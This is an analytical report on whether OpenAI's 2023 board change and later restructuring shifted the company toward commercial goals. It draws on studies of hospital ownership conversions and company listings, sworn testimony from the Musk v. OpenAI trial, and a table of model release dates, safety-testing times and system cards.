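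The rise in deaths within 30 days was smaller and not statistically significant. This fits the theory of contract failure, under which a profit-seeking hospital has more to gain from cutting care when outsiders are unlikely to notice. Outsiders can easily connect a death in the first few weeks to the hospital, but a death ten months later could have many causes.

However, the 9-point figure is uncertain. The sample contained more than 73,000 admissions, but its averages imply that only about 200 of them fell in the two years after a conversion to for-profit status. The true rise could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 17 points. When the researchers compared hospitals within the same area, rather than each hospital with its own past, the rise was 12 points, 5 of which remained after the third year. The evidence for harm is therefore stronger than the evidence about how large it was or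 how long it lasted.

Joynt and her colleagues suggested that conversions might have become safer since then because of the national programme that publishes hospitals' quality scores and today's influential consumer groups, neither of which existed in the 1990s. If they are right, public measurement can protect patients even when ownership changes. But the two studies differ in precision, and a small sample could have exaggerated the harm found in the earlier one.

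### Public hospitals under private control

*The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares 258 public hospitals that came under private control between 2000 and 2018 with 802 that stayed public and were at least 15 miles from any privatised hospital. The distance kept patients switching between nearby hospitals from distorting the comparison. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the privatisations.

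The privatised hospitals had been running losses of about 4% of revenue. Under private control, revenue per patient rose by about 6%, enough for a small surplus. The number of patients fell by 8.4%, and the number on Medicaid, who bring in less money, fell by nearly 15%. Other hospitals seem to have taken in most of the non-Medicaid patients but not the Medicaid patients, since Medicaid admissions fell by 4% across the local market. They fell by 12% in markets dominated by a few hospitals and did not fall in more competitive ones.

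The January 2023 version of the paper left quality of care to future research. Duggan and colleagues later added patient records and found that deaths among elderly patients had risen. They estimated that by the end of the period, the 258 privatisations were causing about 920 additional deaths a year and saving local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 saved per additional death.

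| | Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) | Duggan and colleagues (2023, revised) |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Conversion to for-profit status | Public hospital comes under private control |
| Hospitals that changed | 237 | 258 |
| Comparison group | 631 matched hospitals | 802 hospitals that stayed public |
| Finances | Margins up 1.8 points | Revenue per patient up about 6% |
| Medicaid patients | No clear change in share | Number down by nearly 15% |
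| Deaths among older patients | No clear change | Higher |

These results conflict less than the table suggests. Medicaid patients made up about 20% of patients at the privatised hospitals. If their number falls by 15% while the total falls by 8.4%, their share drops by 1.4 points, to about 18.6%. Joynt's confidence interval for the same share ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 0.8, so her study could not have ruled out the shift that Duggan and his colleagues found. The death estimates are also compatible. A total of 920 deaths a year across 258 hospitals is between three and four per hospital. Joynt's interval extends to two extra deaths per 1,000 Medicare patients, or about the same number at a hospital that treats about 1,800 of them a year.

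The studies also looked at different events. Only 28% of the privatisations involved a for-profit operator. In the rest, a private nonprofit took over the hospital. Most of these hospitals therefore got new managers with a mandate to stop losing money but no shareholders to pay, which makes Duggan's study more relevant to a change of control than its title suggests. The averages don't show how much of the effect came from the hospitals taken over by for-profit operators.

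Recent research tends to find harm. Researchers led by Benjamin Goodair at Oxford reviewed 13 studies from high-income countries and concluded that quality typically falls when public hospitals go private (Medical Xpress, 2024). In September 2025, another team compared 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 293 that were not. Emergency department deaths at the acquired hospitals rose by seven per 10,000 visits, or 13%, relative to the comparison hospitals (Applied Radiology, *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality*). The researchers suspected staff cuts. But private equity firms often buy hospitals that are already for-profit, so this is evidence about owners who want more profit, and only indirectly about the loss of a charitable mission.

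### Separating the conversion from the trouble before it

Nonprofit hospitals mostly convert after years of weak finances, often as a last resort before closing. Care at these hospitals might have got worse under any owner, or improved simply because a buyer brought cash. To separate the effect of conversion from these other causes, Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, scored each state's laws from 0 to 3 by the number of hurdles a conversion had to clear, such as approval by the attorney general. The scores changed 29 times, apparently for reasons that had little to do with how the states' hospitals were performing. Hospitals in states with more hurdles were less likely to convert, so the laws created differences in ownership that did not depend on the hospitals' own troubles.

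The sample had 5,064 hospitals, of which 509 converted. For-profit status reduced emergency room spending and care for Medicaid patients, and it increased surgery, which is more profitable. It also increased the number of intensive care beds for surgical patients and reduced the number for others. Nonprofit hospitals near a converted one treated more emergency patients and had higher emergency costs. In areas with only one hospital, conversion had no detectable effect on deaths.

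The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. Herpfer and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a hospital's likelihood of being for-profit lowered emergency spending by $55,000 per bed. The average hospital spent only about $40,000 per bed, so the estimate cannot describe a typical hospital. The researchers attributed its size to the kind of hospital whose conversion depends on the law, probably one in deep financial trouble.

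They also found no clear increase in overall profit. The hospitals saved on unprofitable care but lost tax breaks, donations and grants. Herpfer told the Darden School of Business that "the whole thing looks like a wash". On this account, the public had been funding the charity care through tax breaks, and the hospitals stopped providing it once they lost that funding.

The tax code lists what a nonprofit hospital must do to keep its exemption, including running an emergency room open to everyone. Most of the services that hospitals cut after converting were on that list. The nonprofits may therefore have served their communities mainly because specific rules required it, and only partly because their boards cared about the mission. In an earlier study that Herpfer and colleagues describe, Duggan found that private nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded similarly to a profitable opportunity.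 Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, also found reasons to doubt the nonprofit boards, which were larger than for-profit boards and had more employee members, less industry expertise and weaker incentives.

Boards also changed after conversion. Among the hospitals with data, the chance of having at least one director with a business or law degree rose by 27 percentage points, and the chance of having at least one doctor on the board fell by 38 points. These figures come from a simpler comparison that does not use the state laws, so they do not prove that conversion caused the changes. But the hospitals took on a commercial purpose first and then chose directors to suit it, as may also have happened with OpenAI's two bank chiefs.

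### Companies that listed and companies that withdrew

A company may go public just after its best research has paid off, when it needs money to sell the results. Its research might then become less original even if it had stayed private. To account for this, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that filed for a listing and completed it with companies that filed but withdrew and stayed private.

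That comparison is still not fair, because the companies that withdrew may have been weaker. Bernstein therefore used movements in the NASDAQ index during the weeks after filing, when a company gauges investors' interest. If the market falls in those weeks, a listing raises less money and the company is more likely to withdraw. A few bad weeks in the market should have no direct effect on what a company's scientists invent years later, so they are a roughly random influence on which companies list.

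Suppose 100 companies file to go public just before the market rises, and 90 of them list. Another 100 file just before it falls, and only 70 list. Years later, the first group's patents have an average quality score of 55, and the second group's have 65. If the timing was luck, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the 10-point gap must come from the 20 extra companies that listed in the first group. Dividing 10 by 0.2, the difference in the share of companies that listed, gives an estimated loss of 50 points for each company that lists because the market rose. Such a company would score 50 after listing if it would have scored 100 as a private company.

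The numbers in that example are invented, but the result is close to what Bernstein reported in a 2011 version of the paper, where going public cut the novelty of innovation by 50% relative to staying private. In the published version, Bernstein also describes how this happened. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. But the newly public companies also hired new people and acquired innovations from outside, so what they could offer overall suffered less than their own research did.

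*Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes another study, in the Journal of Marketing Research, that looked at products. It found that companies introduced more innovations after listing, and more varieties of each, but that these were less groundbreaking. Counting launches alone would make such a company look more innovative.

Bernstein's method estimates the effect of going public on companies whose decision to list depended on a few weeks of share prices. A lab that burns tens of billions of dollars a year may have to list in almost any market, so the estimate may not apply to it. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, much of which appears in papers or stays secret. And ordinary listed companies, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, answer to shareholders who elect the board.

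The departure of inventors is the finding most likely to apply to AI labs, because staff who can sell their shares have less reason to stay, whoever appoints the directors. But OpenAI's employees could sell some of their shares by early 2024, so part of this effect may have come well before any listing. It is harder to tell whether a fall in novelty would be bad at an AI lab than at an ordinary technology company, because less original research on capabilities might slow the arrival of dangerous models, but less original research on safety would leave the lab worse prepared for them.

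### How far the comparison with hospitals goes

Hospitals that became more commercial expanded profitable services and reduced unprofitable ones, even within intensive care. A lab might do the same with safety. Business customers will pay for a model that does not leak their data or insult their clients, so a more commercial lab could spend more on that kind of safety work. It would have less reason to fund research on dangers that no customer has asked about. Total safety spending could stay flat or even rise while that research shrank, so a useful test of the labs has to measure the two kinds of safety work separately.

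The legal changes at OpenAI were milder than most of these conversions. In nearly 60% of the privatisations that Duggan and colleagues studied, the government kept the buildings and equipment and handed over the management. OpenAI's nonprofit did roughly the reverse in 2025, keeping the power to appoint the directors while other investors held most of the shares. According to Jotwell, shareholders largely replace the state as a hospital's overseers after it converts, whereas OpenAI still has a charity at the top that the attorneys general supervise. The hospital evidence therefore gives little reason to expect effects of the same size from OpenAI's restructuring. It is even less useful for understanding November 2023, when OpenAI's directors changed but its legal form did not.

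Competition also works differently among AI labs than among hospitals. Medicaid patients lost access to care only where a few hospitals dominated the market, presumably because patients elsewhere could go to another hospital. But having several labs to choose from does not protect people who are harmed by a model they never used.

The biggest difference is that harm would be harder to detect at AI labs. Duggan and his colleagues could detect three or four extra deaths a year per hospital only by combining data from hundreds of hospitals over many years. The worst accidents at an AI lab would be far rarer, and there are only a few labs to study. If a change of control doubled a lab's yearly chance of a catastrophic accident from 1% to 2%, the lab would still have a 90% chance of going five years without one, compared with 95% under the old board. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore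 be almost no evidence that the change had been safe.

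## Testimony and documents from OpenAI's 2023 board crisis

The week in which OpenAI's board changed is unusually well documented, because Elon Musk sued the company in 2024 and lawyers on both sides questioned many of the people involved under oath. Their messages and testimony record what they wanted and the order in which they acted, but can't make up for the lack of other labs to compare with OpenAI.

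### Five days in November

In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at the company, and the outside directors D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. Several other directors had left earlier that year. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The outside directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked him for evidence. Sutskever, who wanted the board to dismiss Altman, wrote a 52-page memo accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to the three outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go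 away.

The directors voted to dismiss Altman on 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, and announced the decision the next day. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Toner later testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the decision. Murati privately supported the dismissal at first, but she was also in touch with Altman about his possible return. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that when he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied "Sam this is very bad".

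That weekend the directors spoke with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic's executives in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner has denied that she brought about the call or that the other directors favoured a merger.

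Microsoft, the investor with the most to lose, had put in $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). GeekWire reported that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the court the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Almost immediately after the dismissal, Microsoft drew up a plan to take OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff into an organisation it controlled, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella testified that he feared a mass departure, which would have been "obviously bad for Microsoft". He called the affair "amateur city" and complained that the directors had never explained their decision to him.

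Employees also had money at stake. Their share sale to Thrive Capital had not closed, and if the company collapsed, they would lose the chance to sell at a valuation of more than $80 billion.

On Sunday night, after talks about Altman's return had failed, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. By Monday morning, more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. Later that day, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, and according to the account of Murati's deposition, the final number was above 750. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman. He said in his deposition that he had not expected the staff to feel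 strongly either way.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed the letter because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to Sarkari Forms. She was only one of 750 signatories, but her testimony and Sutskever's signature show that people with serious doubts about Altman's leadership or OpenAI's direction also signed. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how badly employees wanted to keep the company together than of their reasons, including any support for the share sale or a more commercial OpenAI.

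The two sides reached an agreement in principle late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Of the six directors who had begun the week, only D'Angelo stayed. Messages from those days, disclosed in full during Nadella's testimony, show Microsoft executives and Altman discussing candidates for the new board. Altman, whom the old board was meant to supervise, and Microsoft, the investor it was meant to resist, thus both had a voice in the search for its successors, though the messages do not establish that either had the final say. Their victory was also incomplete. Altman and Brockman had to give up their seats, Altman accepted an investigation into the events, and Sutskever recalled that D'Angelo, who kept his seat, had probably asked him for the memo.

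### The reasons the directors gave under oath

Toner testified about a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, according to Lopatto's (2026) trial notes. The former directors have never claimed that a single lie or a dangerous product led them to act. Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being well informed, and that the episode convinced her Altman did not want to help the board do its job of oversight.

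McCauley described three groups of concerns in her video deposition: Altman's resistance to oversight, his dishonesty, and complaints from senior executives. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 believing that its structure could withstand pressure from investors. But the structure depended on managers keeping the directors informed, and she had come to doubt that the nonprofit was really overseeing its company just as the safety stakes were about to rise. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* recounts that she also discussed an occasion when Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

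In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to do this. He discussed her possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. In the weeks before Altman's dismissal, then, some directors were considering removing Toner while others were losing confidence in Altman, and whichever side won was likely to reshape the board.

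Safety came up mainly as a question of whether Altman had been honest. In one part of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting the view of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, about the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. The model at issue was GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever heard this from Murati and never checked it with Kwon. When asked in 2025 whether the model had gone through the review, he said he didn't know, and added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo did not prove the accusation, which would be serious if true, because directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot rely on what they hear about safety reviews.

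### The outside review

Taylor and Summers, two of the three directors on the new board, oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. It found that the former directors were entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not oblige them to. It also criticised them for acting quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

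OpenAI published only a summary of these findings. It withheld the interviews and documents, and did not say which statements had led the directors to stop trusting Altman. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the lawyers thought the accusations of lying were true, false or impossible to settle. The lawyers could have concluded that trust broke down without deciding who was to blame.

Sworn testimony has since supported parts of the review. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested several people the directors might consult, but he never discussed with the directors whether they had done so. He knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, although he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. The review still calls for caution because the new directors owed their seats to the settlement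 that brought Altman back, and they returned him to the board on the day they announced the findings.

The review and the former directors disagree less than they seem to. Toner and McCauley complained that they could not trust Altman's information, including information about safety. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale classed this as a problem of trust, but calling it a failure of safety oversight would be equally reasonable. Both accounts rule out the popular story that the board dismissed Altman because it had discovered a dangerous model or wanted to stop a particular release. Shear likewise posted on 20 November 2023 that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

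### Musk's lawsuit and the trial

In his suit, Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission he had supported with $38 million in early donations. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, which he narrowed to two shortly before the trial, Fortune (2026) reported. These were breach of charitable trust (using charitable assets for something other than their intended purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping benefits that it would be unfair to keep). Musk sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. He also asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

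The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. It was a poor test of whether a new board had changed OpenAI, because Musk blamed the same two executives for what happened before and after November 2023. Neither side had to prove that the old and new directors would have made different decisions.

Campbell came closest to addressing that question. She testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products while she was there, and that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She left after the company dissolved her team at the end of 2024. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power, which OpenAI was getting through Microsoft, but she said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her testimony is evidence that staff noticed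 a shift, but she did not claim to know which decisions the new directors had made differently, and the shift she described had started before they arrived.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about what a nonprofit's directors should do. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. He also argued that the nonprofit had twice given up valuable rights without properly assessing what it got in return, in Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023 and in the recapitalisation of 2025. A new board had replaced the old one between those deals, so if Schizer is right, the nonprofit bargained weakly with investors under both boards.

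Microsoft's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer said the nonprofit could have had more. Both were talking about the nonprofit's wealth rather than its control, and a foundation can be very rich and still do little to restrain the company it owns.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions and that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). They portrayed Musk's suit as an attempt to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI. Altman repeated OpenAI's older claim that Musk had sought control, adding that Musk had pushed for a merger with Tesla and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Nadella said that Musk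 had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any special commitments, and that he himself had seen the partnership as commercial from the start, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. These replies cast doubt on Musk as a defender of OpenAI's mission but provide little evidence that OpenAI kept to it.

### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, as reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. Under the verdict form, jurors who found a claim too late were to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or enriched anyone unjustly. The court therefore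 never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and the verdict is not proof either way.

The dates in Musk's case against OpenAI have some bearing on when any drift occurred. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-offs as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, depending on the claim. Jurors found that any harm to Musk came before them. Musk testified that the $10 billion investment in 2023 convinced him that OpenAI was straying. All these dates precede the board change of November 2023, so even Musk, who accused OpenAI most loudly of betraying its mission, thought the betrayal was under way while Toner and McCauley were still directors.

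Musk promised to appeal, but a party usually has to wait for the whole case to end, and the judge had set aside the suit's competition claims for a second phase. On 19 May Musk asked the court for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By the autumn the court had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). Some headlines about a Musk appeal concern a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

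An appeal would be difficult. Whether a claim came too late was largely a question of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. But the law professor Shari Diamond explained in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has no standing with a higher court. Even a successful appeal might only send the claims back for another trial.

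In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute. If mediation fails, the second phase will examine whether OpenAI's arrangements with Microsoft and other investors harmed competition. The judge has expressed doubts about those claims, given how fiercely AI companies compete. Neither a settlement nor a ruling on competition would establish whether OpenAI kept its founding promises.

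### How far to trust the witnesses

Almost everyone who testified had something to gain or protect. Several witnesses also gave some testimony that went against their own interests, and that testimony deserves more weight.

| Witness | Reason for caution | Point in the witness's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Owns a competitor of OpenAI | Asked for damages to go to OpenAI's charity |
| Altman | Stood to lose his job | Conceded that he had heard people call him deceptive |
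| Sutskever | Helped to dismiss Altman, then reversed himself | Holds a stake in OpenAI, yet stood by what he had believed about Altman |
| Murati | Supplied evidence against Altman and briefly replaced him | Criticised Musk's management as well |
| Toner and McCauley | Have a decision of their own to defend | Toner admitted how little the board had known |
| Nadella | His company was a defendant and a major investor | Admitted that Microsoft's own interests were at risk |
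| Campbell | Left when OpenAI dissolved her team | Said that xAI was probably worse on safety, though Musk's side had called her as a witness |
| Schizer | Had earned at least $300,000 from Musk's side | Spoke about nonprofit duties, his own field |

Sutskever had reasons to protect OpenAI. He said that his financial interest in the company had grown since he left, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. He nevertheless confirmed that he had believed Altman to be a habitual liar and had wanted him gone. He also acknowledged weaknesses in his evidence. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, as did its claims that Altman and Brockman had each been pushed out of an earlier employer, and he had not checked either claim with the people concerned.

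The witnesses against Altman are therefore less independent than they look. If Murati was wrong about an incident, then Sutskever repeated her error and the directors may have acted on it, so their agreement could be worth little more than her word alone. On other matters they had firsthand knowledge. Toner knew from her own experience that she had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Murati testified that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman told the court that he believed he was an honest person, then changed his answer to a plain yes when Musk's lawyer challenged the wording, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. There is a strong case that the directors sincerely distrusted him, but a much weaker one that each of their accusations was accurate.

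### What the old board might have done

The reported testimony contains no case in which the old directors blocked a release that the new ones then approved. It suggests that the old board was seldom in a position to block anything. Its directors learned about ChatGPT from social media, so they did not restrain its launch, and Microsoft also made its largest investment during their tenure. The new board may therefore have given up very little of the control that the old one exercised in practice.

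But the old directors were trying to change how the board operated, and if they had succeeded, the new chief executive would have answered to them. Evidence about what would have followed is thin and mixed. Shear wrote that he would not have taken the job without "board support for commercializing our awesome models", which suggests that the directors intended to keep selling products. But when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever recalled the exchange in his deposition, and the staff letter had reported it at the time. If the remark reflected the board's view, these directors would have been more willing than most to accept a delay that hurt the company. Sutskever, who had voted with them, said that he disagreed with Toner.

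A third possibility, which neither Musk nor OpenAI had much reason to explore in court, is that keeping the old board could have made the development of OpenAI's technology more commercial than replacing the board did, even if every old director had put the mission first. If the directors had held out, they might have lost most of the staff. Microsoft had prepared to hire those employees, so they would probably have continued much of the same work at a conventional listed company, with directors elected by shareholders and no nonprofit in control.

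## Product releases and safety testing before and after the board change

The public record allows a rough check of whether the new directors gave commercial goals more weight. If they did, OpenAI should have started releasing models faster or testing them for less time after November 2023, by more than the earlier trend would predict. Release dates are useful evidence because, unlike testimony, they do not depend on anyone's memory or motives.

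### What outsiders can measure

Researchers can easily calculate the interval between major releases from public launch dates, once they have decided which releases are major. The time between finishing a model and launching it is a better guide to caution, but labs rarely publish it. GPT-4 is an exception. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023, about seven months later. For newer models, the finish date is less clear because developers keep adjusting the model and its safeguards during testing.

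Some outside testers publish the dates of their work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of biological risks in OpenAI's latest flagship model. SecureBio had 15 working days between getting access on 26 October and delivering its final report on Friday 13 November. OpenAI launched the model the following Tuesday. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations.

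It would be even more useful to know how long a lab's own safety staff had to consider the results, because results that arrive the night before a launch can hardly change it, however long the tests took. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires a rough estimate of the time staff had for full credit.

System cards are simpler to check, since a card either appears on launch day, appears later or never appears.

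A researcher can also count the share of launches that are consumer or revenue products. For OpenAI, this share was already close to its maximum before the board changed, so it has had little room to rise since. The company sold access to GPT-3 from 2020, added a paid plan to ChatGPT within three months of its launch and charged for GPT-4 from the first day. OpenAI's own labels are also of little help in identifying these products. It files seven of the nine releases it lists from July to early November 2026 under "Product", but it files GPT-6 Astra, which it also sells, under "Research".

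The table lists OpenAI's main launches. The dates from December 2025 to April 2026 match those of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A dash means that a figure is missing, not that OpenAI skipped a test or didn't publish a card.

| Date | Launch | Testing time | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2, released in stages | Nearly nine months from the first version to the full one | Before system cards |
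| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3, through a commercial interface for developers | — | Before system cards |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | — | None |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Six months, including other safety work | Same day |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | — | None of its own |
| **17–22 November 2023** | **Most of the board replaced** | | |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Several months for outside testers, by OpenAI's account | 87 days later |
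| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | — | Same day |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | — | Same day |
| 2 February 2025 | Deep research | — | 23 days later |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | — | Same day |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | — | None |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Days, by press accounts | Same day |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | — | Same day |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | — | Addendum to GPT-5's card |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | — | Update to GPT-5's card |
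| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | — | — |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | — | — |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | — | — |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | — | — |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | — | Same day |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 22 days from one outside tester's first access to launch | Same day |

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI said that it had worked on GPT-4's safety for six months before the launch, studying the risks and revising the model, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The Financial Times made the contrast with later models public in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published five days before OpenAI launched o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Testers had only days to evaluate o3 and complained of less thorough tests and too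 few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important.

The Financial Times also questioned what OpenAI was testing. The company had promised to check whether someone could make its models more dangerous by fine-tuning them (training them further on specialised data), but it had done this only with older, less capable models. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the promise but said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping it. Former staff said OpenAI often tested checkpoints, earlier versions of a model still in training, and then released a slightly different version.

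OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that no standard required fine-tuning tests and that it documented its methods openly. Outsource Accelerator reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The time spent on safety testing probably did fall between GPT-4 and o3, but comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the change. OpenAI says the six months for GPT-4 included research and repeated changes to the model as well as tests. The few days for o3 were how long particular testers had, and other safety work may have started much earlier. A fair comparison would measure how long the same group of testers had to do the same job on both models.

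GPT-4o launched six months after the board change. In an account published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that its red teamers, outsiders who attack a model to find its flaws, had several months with successive versions before launch. According to Windows Central, OpenAI planned the launch party before it had done the safety tests. Both accounts can be true, since red teamers could have spent months on early versions while the final one got only a hurried check.

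If OpenAI's account is right, testing time fell most steeply between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. The new board had been in place for at least six months by then, so its arrival did not immediately cut testing to days. SecureBio later had more time to test, three weeks in 2026 compared with days for o3's testers, though one tester's experience may not be typical.

OpenAI's record on system cards appears worse under the new board, but the old board's record offers almost nothing to compare it with, because OpenAI published a card with GPT-4 and none with ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo. Under the new board, OpenAI published GPT-4o's card almost three months after releasing the model. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, more than three weeks after paying customers got the tool, which searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1,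 explaining that it was not a frontier model. All three lapses came within a year, in 2024 and 2025.

OpenAI did better with its flagship models of autumn 2026, publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day. The first includes tests by outside groups. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, smaller models may get only an addendum to an earlier card, as GPT-6.1 Terra did. That is reasonable if the models are very similar, but counting cards would not distinguish a full assessment from a short update.

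### Whether the pace changed with the board

OpenAI had already begun releasing products faster before its board changed in November 2023. More than two years passed between GPT-3's commercial release and ChatGPT. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo within a year, the last of them 11 days before the directors dismissed Altman.

The table lists three launches in the year before the dismissal, two in the year after it and seven in the year after that. The increase came about a year after the board changed. The new directors could still have contributed to it, because the launches of 2024 partly reflect earlier decisions, and a policy of moving faster might first have shown up in 2025. But by then OpenAI had also raised more money and faced stronger rivals, and launch dates alone are not enough to separate these causes.

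The answer also depends on what counts as a major release. If only new generations count, the intervals between releases were 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The board change fell in the second interval, which was slightly shorter than the first, and the sharp drop came in the third.

OpenAI looks slower just after the board change if only clear advances in capability count. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering the AI and chip industries, judged that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not more capable. On that view, the next big advance after GPT-4 was o1-preview, 18 months later.

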